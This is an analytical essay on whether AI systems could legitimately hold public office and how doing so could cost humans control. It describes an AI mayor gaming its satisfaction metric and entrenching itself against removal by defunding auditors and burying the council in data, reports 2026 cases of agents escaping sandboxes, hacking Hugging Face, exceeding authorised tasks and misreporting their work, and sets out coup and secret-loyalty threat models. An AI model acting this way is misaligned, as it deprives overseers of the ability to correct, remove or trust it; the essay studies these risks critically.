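Suppose a city has given its AI mayor the power to make zoning decisions, and the mayor bans basement flats on Ruth's street, which runs beside a river. Raz's test would work like this:

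1. Find the reasons Ruth already has. She wants the rent, but she also has strong reasons not to put a tenant in danger of drowning.
2. Compare obeying with judging for herself. The AI has modelled how the river floods, while Ruth has lived there for six years and never seen a flood. She would probably do better to obey.
3. Check that the ban rests on those reasons. A ban meant to please a hotel owner who dislikes competition would not.
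4. Ask whether it matters more to get this decision right or to make it oneself. With a tenant's life at risk, getting it right matters more.

If the ban passes the test, Ruth should let it replace her own estimate of the flood risk, and shouldn't reconsider it whenever she is short of money. This supports the performance argument, because passing depends largely on the AI's skill and the test doesn't require an election.

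However, under Raz's test, the AI could have authority only over particular people on particular matters. If Ruth's neighbor is a hydrologist who has studied the street for decades, the AI may have no authority over what he does about his own basement. He might still have to follow the street's drainage plan, because drains work only if everyone uses the same plan. By the same test, the AI could have authority over most residents about floods but over hardly anyone about which festivals the city should celebrate.

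Deciding for oneself is most important in personal matters. An AI might pick a better husband for Ruth than she would, but she would still be right to choose her own. Zoning is harder to classify. Suppose the plan also replaces the street's community garden with 40 homes. No resident could decide this alone, so it isn't a personal choice like marriage, but it affects what kind of place they live in. Residents might reasonably care about making such a decision together, even if the AI would decide slightly better. Raz's condition was about individuals, so anyone using it to defend the residents' claim to decide would have to argue that communities can also have an interest in deciding for themselves.

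The test also compares obeying an authority with deciding for oneself, not with obeying a different authority, so a human mayor with a good flood engineer could pass it as easily as the AI. Raz also thought that political authorities normally need actual power to do their job. If other people don't obey the AI, it can't coordinate their drains, however good its plan is. Raz therefore supports the claim that skill can help to create authority, but not the claim that the most skilful candidate should get the office.

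### Why being an expert does not make someone the boss

David Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian, for example, knows better than a patient what the patient should eat, but has no right to take the patient's food away.

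Arneson's climbers show why the dietitian example doesn't settle the matter. Ruth's cake is her own business, but everybody on the rope has to take the same route, so someone has to decide for the rest. Jayson Virissimo made a related point in the comments on Econlib, writing that if expertise doesn't justify power over others, being a non-expert doesn't either.

Estlund answers that power needs a justification all reasonable people could accept, a requirement Brennan admits epistocracy seems to fail. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If an AI outscored every human on a government aptitude test, a resident could accept the scores and still object that its writers gave too much weight to economic growth. Estlund thinks people have much less reason to object to a democratic procedure that gives everyone an equal vote and tends to make better decisions than chance. So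 he cares about competence, but only requires a procedure to be good enough, rather than the best available.

He also allows some authority without consent. After a plane crash, a passenger who refuses a flight attendant's reasonable order to help the injured does something wrong. On similar grounds, an AI directing an evacuation during a sudden flood might have authority over residents for that night, but it wouldn't have authority over next year's budget.

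Estlund's objection holds against an AI whose only claim to office is its skill. To answer it, the AI's supporters need to show that the AI got the office in a way that reasonable residents could accept.

### Equality that residents can see

Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise. He reasons that people disagree about justice and tend to judge it from the perspective of their own lives and interests. If one group decides for everybody, the others have to live by that group's judgment of what they are owed. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way that everyone can see.

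Suppose an AI mayor closes the library in a poor district. It may have given the residents' interests the same weight as everyone else's, but they can't tell this from the closure. They know only that something more powerful has decided against them without giving them a say.

Arneson replies that democracy can coexist with terrible inequality. He supposes that the stable Protestant majority in mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland passes laws subordinating Catholics, who can still vote and speak freely. An unelected leader who kept everyone else equal might come closer to a society of equals. If no company or politician controlled it, an AI could be well suited to that role, because no family or religious group would be at the top.

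Arneson's example shows that an equal vote isn't enough, but Christiano agrees with that. He holds that a majority loses its authority when it denies other people's equal standing. He claims that public equality requires an equal say as well as equal rights, and Arneson's example doesn't show that an equal say is unnecessary.

Another of Arneson's examples fits a perfectly benevolent AI well. He imagines a troll under a bridge who could stop people crossing but is certain not to, and everyone knows this. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, so on his view the troll still dominates them. Arneson thinks people can look this troll in the eye, and that living under it may be much better than living among ordinary bullies whom nobody restrains. He is probably right about that comparison, but a city could usually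 appoint an AI that has to leave office when the residents tell it to.

### Danaher and Lazar on procedure

John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy". His "threat of algocracy" is that people could give up legitimate government in exchange for better results. He thinks public decisions are legitimate only if humans can take part in them and understand how they are made. Relying on algorithms that are too complex to follow reduces both participation and understanding. Danaher considers remedies such as human review of the systems and enhancement of human minds, but doubts these would be enough.

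Seth Lazar raises a similar worry on different grounds and is more hopeful about fixing it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that any power of some people over others conflicts, at least at first sight, with individual freedom, equal relationships and a community's ability to govern itself. Good enough results can outweigh these objections, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve something comparably good, and even then the objections remain.

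This is a serious problem for the performance argument even if results matter greatly. If an AI mayor would improve the city's decisions by 20%, and a human mayor with the same AI as an adviser would improve them by 18%, Lazar's condition favors using the AI as an adviser. The AI's supporters would have to show that most of the benefit disappears when a human makes the final decision.

Lazar also argues that legitimate power has to be public, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that officials have the right to use their power and are using it properly. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 litter constables at random but keeps no record of the choice. The next day a constable orders you to pick up somebody else's litter. Neither of you can prove that the constable has authority, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to confer it.

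Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows what explanations can reveal. The government used an automated system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. The system averaged each person's income over time, so someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work and rightly claiming benefits. Once people knew the rule, they could see that the government had no right to apply it.

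A defender of AI mayors might object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose an unexplained drug that works over a well-understood one that doesn't. Lazar replies that trials can show the drug works, that patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients want the same outcome. Those conditions might hold for some of an AI mayor's work, such as predicting floods. They are much less likely to hold for closing a library, where no trial can show whether the closure was right.

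### An elected AI that voters can remove

Suppose voters elect an AI mayor under a law that allows it, for a four-year term, and can vote it out. Estlund's objection then mostly fails, because the AI's claim to be boss rests on the election and not on its expertise. But its supporters must also accept that the better AI has no grounds for complaint if residents elect a mediocre human instead.

The election also gives every resident an equal say, which answers part of Christiano's objection. Residents of the poor district may still be unable to tell whether the AI treated them fairly, but they have as much power as anyone else to remove it. Cities already hire professional managers from elsewhere, and this needn't make residents unequal to each other. I therefore don't think it's decisive to object that people can rule themselves as equals only if their mayor is a fellow citizen.

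Lazar's requirements are harder to meet with a single vote. He compares authorising a ruler to giving consent, which people can withdraw, and which is doubtful if they don't know what they are consenting to. A referendum that gave an AI the mayor's office permanently would have much less force than an election every four years, because residents who changed their minds could not withdraw their consent.

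Voters would also need to know which system they had authorised. If the company secretly replaced the mayor's model halfway through the term, voters would not have authorised the new one, and it would resemble one of the unrecorded litter constables. The city could prevent this without freezing the model by publishing every change and holding a new vote on large ones, such as an update that makes the mayor give parks lower priority.

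So an elected, removable AI could have a right to its office. The procedural objection still applies to AIs that take office without authorisation or that voters can't remove. Whether people could actually remove a very capable AI is partly a technical question.

### An AI that explains itself better than a minister

Ministers often explain their decisions badly. They may forget why they agreed to something, or give a respectable reason in place of an embarrassing one. An AI could answer every resident's questions at any hour, and the city could keep a complete record of what the AI read.

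A city could also test the AI's explanation in a way that it can't test a minister's. Suppose the AI tells Ruth that it banned her flat because floodwater on her street could reach two meters. Officials could rerun the decision with a depth of ten centimeters. If the AI still bans the flat, flood depth was probably not the real reason. They could also change Ruth's name, or move her application from the bottom of the pile to the top, and check that the answer stays the same. Lazar recommends such comparisons but warns that they don't catch every form of discrimination. For example, a system that never sees an applicant's race may infer it from an address.

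He also rejects the excuse that humans can't truly explain themselves either. The explanations he wants are mostly about procedure, such as which rules officials applied, what evidence they used and who gave them permission. A minister can supply these without a perfect account of their own thinking, and so could a city that uses AI, so the demand isn't unfair to AI.

Danaher's objection therefore no longer applies to every algorithm, because residents can know which zoning rule a model applied without understanding the billions of numbers inside it. The objection still applies when an AI's stated reasons fail the tests, or when its real reasons are beyond anyone's understanding. Language models are good at producing reasonable explanations, so an explanation that satisfies Ruth may not describe how the AI reached its decision.

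Danaher's demand for participation also still applies. Ruth could understand the ban completely and still have no way to challenge it. She needs someone to hear her appeal, and it would be a poor appeal if a copy of the same AI heard it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, turns similar ideas into advice for lawmakers, although his aim is public acceptance. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could fail to win that acceptance. His example is social media, which made it far easier for people to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules.

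Abiri proposes that recognised public institutions make the rules for AI, and that people receive reasons in a familiar form and can get an impartial review. In Ruth's case, the city council could adopt the flood rule in public, the city could send her a short letter with a map, and a human board could hear her appeal. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) goes further and suggests that citizens help draft a constitution that developers would have to use in training all the most advanced AI models in their jurisdiction. He concedes that published principles do little to explain individual decisions.

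Acceptance alone wouldn't give the AI a right to rule. Abiri's second look is more valuable than his familiar forms of explanation because it can change a wrong decision, while a letter in a familiar form may only make Ruth feel better about that decision.

### Courts and central banks

The best reply to the demand for elections is that democracies already give power to unelected people. American federal judges can strike down laws and normally serve for life. Central bankers set interest rates that can put thousands of people out of work. If judges and central bankers can hold legitimate power because they are good at difficult work, perhaps an AI can too.

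Many judges and central bankers are unelected, so being unelected doesn't by itself rule out an AI mayor. But judges and central bankers don't hold power only because they are skilled. Elected politicians created their posts and usually choose who fills them. The US president nominates the head of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England's governor must write an open letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Judges have to apply laws that others wrote, and they usually publish their reasons. Other judges can overturn most of their decisions, and legislatures can often change the law.

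These limits mean that the comparison supports the case for an AI mayor much less than the case for an AI with a narrower job. A council might put an AI in charge of the traffic lights and instruct it to shorten ambulance journeys without making bus journeys more than 5% longer. That AI would resemble a central bank with an inflation target. A mayor has to decide how much ambulances matter compared with buses, libraries and taxes, and democracies usually reserve such decisions for people they elect.

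Courts have also been cautious about giving up their own power. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. But it required warnings about the program's limitations and said the scores couldn't determine a sentence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, treats this as an example of Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss, and notes that it works only while judges can think independently of the program.

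Rost argues that democratic theory has always assumed that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds. He gives the example of central banks, which publish minutes, answer questions from legislators and have leaders whom politicians can replace. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still judge the testimony or choose a new governor. If an AI were far more capable than all of its overseers, all three safeguards would weaken at once, because legislators couldn't follow its records, evaluate its answers or tell whether it had failed badly enough to deserve dismissal.

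This is a problem even for Raz's route to authority. Ruth doesn't have to understand the AI's flood model, but Rost points out that people need to be able to judge an authority's track record. An AI that manages a whole region might change so much that nobody could estimate what would have happened without it. It might also influence the statistics that people use to judge it. Rost considers a very capable AI with a limited mandate and assumes it at least tries to do its job, but he still finds structural failures in four of his six tests. He thinks that better institutions might fix two of them, but that the problems of public justification and uncontrolled power would need new political theory.

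His conclusion depends heavily on how he describes the AI. He expects its reasoning to be incomprehensible, because an AI limited to reasoning that humans can understand would lose its advantage. That doesn't always follow, since many solutions, such as a good bus timetable, are hard to find but easy to check. Koster and colleagues drew a simple rule from their AI's policy, and the rule kept most of the policy's advantage.

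Rost also applies standards designed for human institutions, as he acknowledges, and he treats failure on any one of the six tests as enough to reject a proposal. He admits that existing unelected institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. Someone who would keep central banks despite this can't reject an AI just because it falls short on one of the tests.

His argument is much stronger when people can neither understand the AI's reasons nor check its results. The comparison with central banks then fails, because legislators could not independently tell whether the AI was doing its job. The comparison holds for an AI that is only somewhat better than human officials at a limited task, and an elected council could have good grounds to give it that task. But the council would have to set the target, be able to measure whether the AI met it, and keep the power to give the job to someone else.

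## How AI in office could cost humans control

A council could lose the power to replace an AI mayor even if the law still guaranteed that power. A capable AI might use its office to pursue aims that nobody intended. Humans might hand over so many decisions, each for a good reason, that they no longer had a real say. Or the people who control the model might use it to take power for themselves.

### An AI mayor with slightly the wrong aim

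Suppose a city trains an AI mayor to keep residents satisfied and measures their satisfaction with a monthly survey. The AI learns to aim for a high survey score, which is nearly the same thing. Loss of control could then follow like this:

1. During a year of trials, the AI raises the score by mending roads and answering letters. Nobody can tell from this whether it aims at satisfied residents or at the score.
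2. The AI takes office. It now draws up the budget, appoints department heads and decides what the council discusses.
3. It finds cheaper ways to raise the score, such as announcing tax cuts just before each survey and paying for them by neglecting the water pipes.
4. An auditor starts asking about the pipes. If the council replaces the AI, it can't go on raising the score, so staying in office helps it to achieve its aim. The same would be true of almost any other aim.
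5. The AI cuts the auditor's budget as part of a general saving, appoints a more agreeable head of finance and sends the council 900 pages of accurate but useless figures. A mayor is allowed to do all of this.
6. By the time the council wants to remove the AI, most of the evidence is in systems that the AI runs, along with the payroll and the emergency phone lines.

Human mayors have tried most of these tricks. But mayors need staff to carry them out, and staff can refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI agents had replaced most of the staff, fewer people would be able to notice.

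A state government could probably dismiss an AI mayor, borrow staff from other cities and put up with a few bad months. A national government has no government above it, and an AI leading one might command the police and soldiers who would otherwise remove it.

The fourth step is the most disputed. Rost notes a proof by Turner and colleagues that in certain simplified environments the best strategies tend to involve gaining and keeping power, but a trained AI needn't behave like the ideal planner in a proof. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when people correct it or switch it off. Rost argues that an AI far more capable than its overseers would be corrigible only if it wanted to be, or if its designers had built in limits it couldn't get round, however intelligent it was. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either. Rost also acknowledges that an AI might work out for itself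 that keeping people's trust helps it to govern.

An AI that is only slightly better than a human mayor may be unable to stop a determined council. But this becomes less reassuring as the AI gets more capable, even as the performance argument for putting it in office gets stronger.

### Whether today's agents stay within their authority

No AI has yet held an office that it could refuse to leave. There is evidence from 2026 on the related question of whether AI agents stay within the authority people give them.

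In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The agents were supposed to work offline. They found ways to reach the internet and contact each other, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were looking for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

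Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on anyway. They had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Human oversight was slow. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the forbidden behavior in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July weren't clear on its significance. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several chances to act. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only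 at July 7 to 13, as Fortune (2026) noted. The account of what happened in May therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

In September OpenAI shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it misreported what it had done. An AI mayor with this fault might tell the council that it had only asked a builder for a quote when it had already signed the contract.

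The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised cyberattack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model and none for one older still. It sometimes attacked even after the testers had told it that anything not on their list was off limits. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. The figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack.

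METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside four large AI companies. The list shows that such behavior happens but not how often, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

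None of these agents tried to keep a public office, and a hacking test with weakened safeguards is a poor guide to how often an agent would overstep while drafting a budget. OpenAI also deserves credit for testing GPT-6.1 Astra and holding it back. The more worrying finding for a city is that the model got better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to get the balance right, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An AI mayor would have to be persistent enough to keep working on a problem after a contractor said no, but it would be dangerous if it persisted in the same way after the council said no.

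### How sensible delegations add up

Humans could also lose control even if no AI disobeys an instruction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the army. People rarely notice how much this need protects them, because every government so far has had it.

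AI could remove the need bit by bit:

1. AI does more of the country's work. The government collects less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI.
2. Educated workers matter less to the economy, so the government has less reason to pay for good schools.
3. AI replaces many clerks, police officers and soldiers. Those people could have refused a cruel order, and a government that relied on them had to avoid angering them and their families. Strikes and protests lose force for the same reason.
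4. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. The law gets too complicated for citizens to challenge without AI of their own.
5. Elections still take place, but the winners have less reason to do what voters want and less understanding of the machinery that is supposed to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. The comparison supports the first step, but it doesn't show that decline is inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, so it isn't a test of what happens when a government needs its citizens for almost nothing.

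One remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. This would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the government while it no longer depended on them. The government could threaten to stop paying its critics.

Humans could lose control even without AI officeholders, though putting AIs in office would speed up the loss. A human minister may resign over a bad order, so replacing the minister with an AI removes one more person whose cooperation the government needs.

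A single AI's powers could also grow like this. Rost describes three ways a limited mandate expands, and a city could easily experience all of them. Suppose an AI runs the traffic lights so well that the council votes to let it run bus timetables and parking charges too. Then, during a flood, the AI directs the evacuation without authority. It saves lives, so the council approves its actions afterwards and lets it keep the emergency powers. Finally, road repairs affect traffic, so it seems reasonable to give the AI a say in the road budget. The council has acted democratically at each step, but it never decided to let an AI run most of the city.

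Rost draws a comparison with the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. A city could guard against this by making some of the AI's limits hard to change, agreeing in advance what it may do in a flood, and letting an independent body settle disputes about where its job ends.

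### Why refusing or reversing is hard

A city could refuse to hand decisions to an AI, but it might lose jobs to cities that do. Suppose two neighboring cities both take three weeks to approve a building permit. One hands the decision to an AI and cuts the wait to an hour. Some builders move their projects there, and the other city's mayor has to explain the lost jobs. The easiest response is to copy the neighbor, even if most residents of both cities would have preferred to keep human planners.

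Competition between cities is fairly mild, because few people move over a slow permit, but competition between countries could be severe. A government whose generals take an hour to approve each move may fear a rival whose AI takes a second. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect national limits to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Companies also have a reason to evade expensive limits.

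Taking a decision back from an AI is usually harder than refusing to hand it over. Suppose a city lets an AI decide building permits, and builders no longer have to wait three weeks for an answer. Ten years later, the city has no planning department. Its planners have retired, and few young people have trained for the job because they expected AI to do it. To take the decision back, the city would have to spend years recruiting and training planners while builders complained about the return of the three-week wait.

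A city whose permits, taxes and accounts all run through one AI would find it hard to switch to another system, a problem historians of technology call lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that lock-in often comes from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others, more than from one technology being better. His example is the width of railway tracks. Britain settled its dispute over track widths by law in 1846, and the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Once trains, bridges and stations fit one width, a railway can't sensibly switch to another on its own.

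### When the AI obeys the wrong people

An AI that does exactly what its controllers want can still leave everybody else without control. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a report on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Forethought mainly worried that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup has always needed, the same worry that led Scott Alexander to propose AI soldiers loyal to democracy.

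It described three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty that testers didn't find. And a few people could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Public office makes the first two much more serious. Suppose a president puts AI in charge of the tax office, the police and the running of elections, arguing that it is cheap and can't be bribed. All three systems take instructions from the president's office. A president who wanted to stop a vote count used to need hundreds of police officers to obey, and some of them would have refused or warned the opposition. Now the president needs to give only one instruction, and the AI can also open tax investigations into anyone who objects.

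If an AI holds public office, someone who has secretly made it loyal to them could control the government without a coup. For example, if an engineer had trained the model to favor one company's interests, the government would already favor them. There would be no visible seizure of power, and the AI would give a plausible explanation for each decision.

Forethought's remedies included training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, searching models for secret loyalties, and spreading access to the most powerful systems. Plotters might also lose control to the AI they used. They would have to trust it with the police and the army, and would be unlikely to get help checking it from the people they had just overthrown. If the AI had aims of its own, a coup would give it a good opportunity to pursue them.

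### How likely reversal has to be

Most people would accept some risk from AI in office if the benefit were large enough. A rough calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows where they disagree.

Suppose that giving an office to an AI brings a benefit of 2 units per term. Each term there is also a 1% chance of a failure that does 1,000 units of harm if humans can't reverse it and none if they can. If humans can reverse it with probability *r*, the expected harm per term is 0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − *r*), or 10(1 − *r*). Giving the AI the office is worthwhile only if this is less than 2, so *r* has to exceed 0.8.

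In other words, humans would have to be able to undo more than four out of five disasters. Small changes to the guesses give very different answers:

| Gain per term | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Delegation pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1,000 | *r* is above 0.8 |
| 6 | 1% | 1,000 | *r* is above 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 | always, even if *r* is 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 1,000 | *r* is above 0.96 |
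| 2 | 1% | 10,000 | *r* is above 0.98 |

Nobody knows whether the chance of failure for a real AI mayor is closer to 0.1% or 5%, so a city can't rely on the calculation to decide. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of human control would be too bad to measure with any number would refuse to put an AI in office unless the decision was certain to be reversible. But by the same reasoning, they would have to refuse almost anything with a remote chance of catastrophe.

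The value of *r* is partly under human control, and an incident at OpenAI gives some hints about it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got online when it was supposed to be offline. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This suggests that reversal is likely when a company's own security staff are watching and can switch the system off. But a city might hesitate for much longer to switch off an AI mayor, because doing so could disrupt services such as ambulances, and even in two and a half hours the mayor could sell a lot of land.

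Rost stresses that a legal power to override an AI is of little use unless people can exercise it in practice. Even if a charter lets the council dismiss the AI mayor by a simple majority, *r* is well below 1 if nobody else knows how to pay the staff or run the water system.

*r* could also fall over time. Suppose it starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.05 each term as experienced officials retire. The expected net gain is 1.5 units in the first term, zero in the fourth and negative from the fifth. A council that judged the arrangement by its first term would think it worthwhile. The calculation also optimistically assumes that a reversed failure causes no loss. If putting things right still means losing 100 units, *r* has to exceed about 0.89 for the expected net gain to be positive.

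If 1,000 cities put the same AI model in office, a single fault could make them all fail at once, and none would have staff to spare for the others. If they used different systems, about ten would fail in a typical term, and the other 990 could send help.

### What the critics say

Much of this is speculative. No country has reached the point where it hardly needs its citizens. The argument also has five steps, and even if each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But that would still be an alarming chance of losing control for good.

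Jedlička argues more specifically that Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment describes how each loss of influence leads to the next but leaves out how people would fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States and may cope better.

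This is a good reason to doubt that people will lose power smoothly and everywhere. It gives less reason to expect a good outcome, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and Jedlička himself expects serious conflict. Strikes work because somebody needs the strikers' labor. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will reduce that need, people have more power to set limits on AI now than they will have later.

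Defenders of AI mayors can argue that a city is a fairly safe place to try one. A mayor has no army, courts can strike down unlawful decisions, and a state or national government can usually take over a failing city. A city's failure would do less harm than a national one, and outside intervention makes it easier to reverse. These safeguards support a trial in one city, provided the city keeps its planning department in working order. They would be weaker if thousands of cities used the same model, or if the judges and state officials meant to step in also relied on it.

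One reply is that human rulers with obedient AI may be more dangerous than AI rulers. Dictators have killed millions of people without AI. A fair comparison therefore has to count the risk from the human who would otherwise hold the office. If that human carries an expected loss of 3 units per term, *r* needs to exceed only 0.5 in the original example. This adjustment hardly matters for the mayor of a small town, who poses almost no such risk, but it could decide the question for a president with AI police.

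It is hard to say what a safe AI would be like, because one that always obeys would suit a tyrant, while one that can refuse orders might refuse to step down. One possible compromise is an AI that may refuse to help a would-be tyrant, as a clerk might refuse to falsify a vote count, but never resists when people switch it off or replace it. However, the tyrant could then replace it with a model that obeys, unless the law gave the decision to replace it to several people who didn't all answer to the same ruler.

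## The 2026 dispute among AI companies over handing government to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about what people at Anthropic privately believed about handing control to AI. They also disagreed about whether anyone building very capable AI had a plan to keep humans in charge. None of them said that humans should hand over control.

### From August to the DealBook Summit

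Sam Altman had raised the subject in August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026), his main worry then was that a handful of companies or people would control AI, which is a different danger from AI itself taking control.

In September Altman seemed to side with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreeing that companies needed to "pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. By early November he was warning people not to surrender decisions to advanced AI, as reported in Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

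Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, named the opposing view the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October. OpenAI published the lecture on November 18 as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

In the copy on his own site, Hyperdimensional, Ball asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than rival companies where humans work with AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners let the AI run it. If this happens throughout the economy, humans lose control of commerce and increasingly of politics. They would no longer run the world, whether they lived very well on the machines' work or gradually stopped mattering.

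Ball was mostly describing a prediction. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people share the consensus because they think this future is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Someone who expects humans to lose control and dreads it is not a handoverist. An unnamed employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he couldn't see any other outcome once superintelligence existed.

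An essay in Forethought's newsletter applies the performance argument to morality. It recommends handing control to AIs that reflect carefully on philosophy, because they would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly.

On the day OpenAI published Ball's essay, Altman appeared at the New York Times' DealBook Summit with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", and Altman said it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman had reportedly once seen advantages in a robot president. Elon Musk has long predicted that humans will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives. Altman said he didn't want to be one, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

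Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, joined the dispute after Anthropic announced a breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem. He wrote on X that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic as the company that wanted a handover.

### What Axios reported about Anthropic

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that "some employees" had reached a consensus that humans would hand over authority, and in many cases should, as long as it was safe.

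Mills didn't name these sources, so readers can't tell how many there were or whether any of them worked for a competitor. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in her report who pushed back against Anthropic were mostly expressing a position that OpenAI often promotes. A consensus among some employees is also hard to interpret, since people who share a view always agree about it.

Mills also cited a slide, which came out in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, apparently discussing the same slide, dates it to 2023 and doubts that the company ever fully approved it. The slide suggests that somebody at Anthropic once thought in these terms, or found them funny, but it's poor evidence of what the company wants now.

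Amodei's own statements are better evidence, because anyone can check them. Mills collected several:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI.
- He said that same month that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons, if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he expected AI systems to lead scientific research and give humans orders.
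- In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

He also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. None of the remarks is about an AI president, but an AI that decided what everyone received would have more power than most presidents.

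An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

### Amodei's case against government by AI

Amodei replied on X the same day, in a long post that NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. His argument against government by AI goes roughly like this:

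1. For thousands of years, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. (Amodei doubts it)
2. Even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. (Moral)
3. Supporters of government by AI make the same claim about better decisions, so the same answer applies to them.
4. Therefore people shouldn't turn government over to AI, even if it would govern better.

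This is a good reply to the performance argument because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. Many people who would never accept a brilliant dictator haven't noticed that a brilliant AI might be the same sort of ruler.

Amodei goes too far when he says that the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to AI. People object to autocrats because nobody chose them and nobody can remove them, but voters would have chosen an AI president elected for four years and could remove it. Amodei could answer that people who let a machine decide for four years aren't governing themselves, and he does write that humans should keep making the political decisions. But that answer needs a further reason why the elected officeholder must be human, and the comparison with autocracy doesn't provide one.

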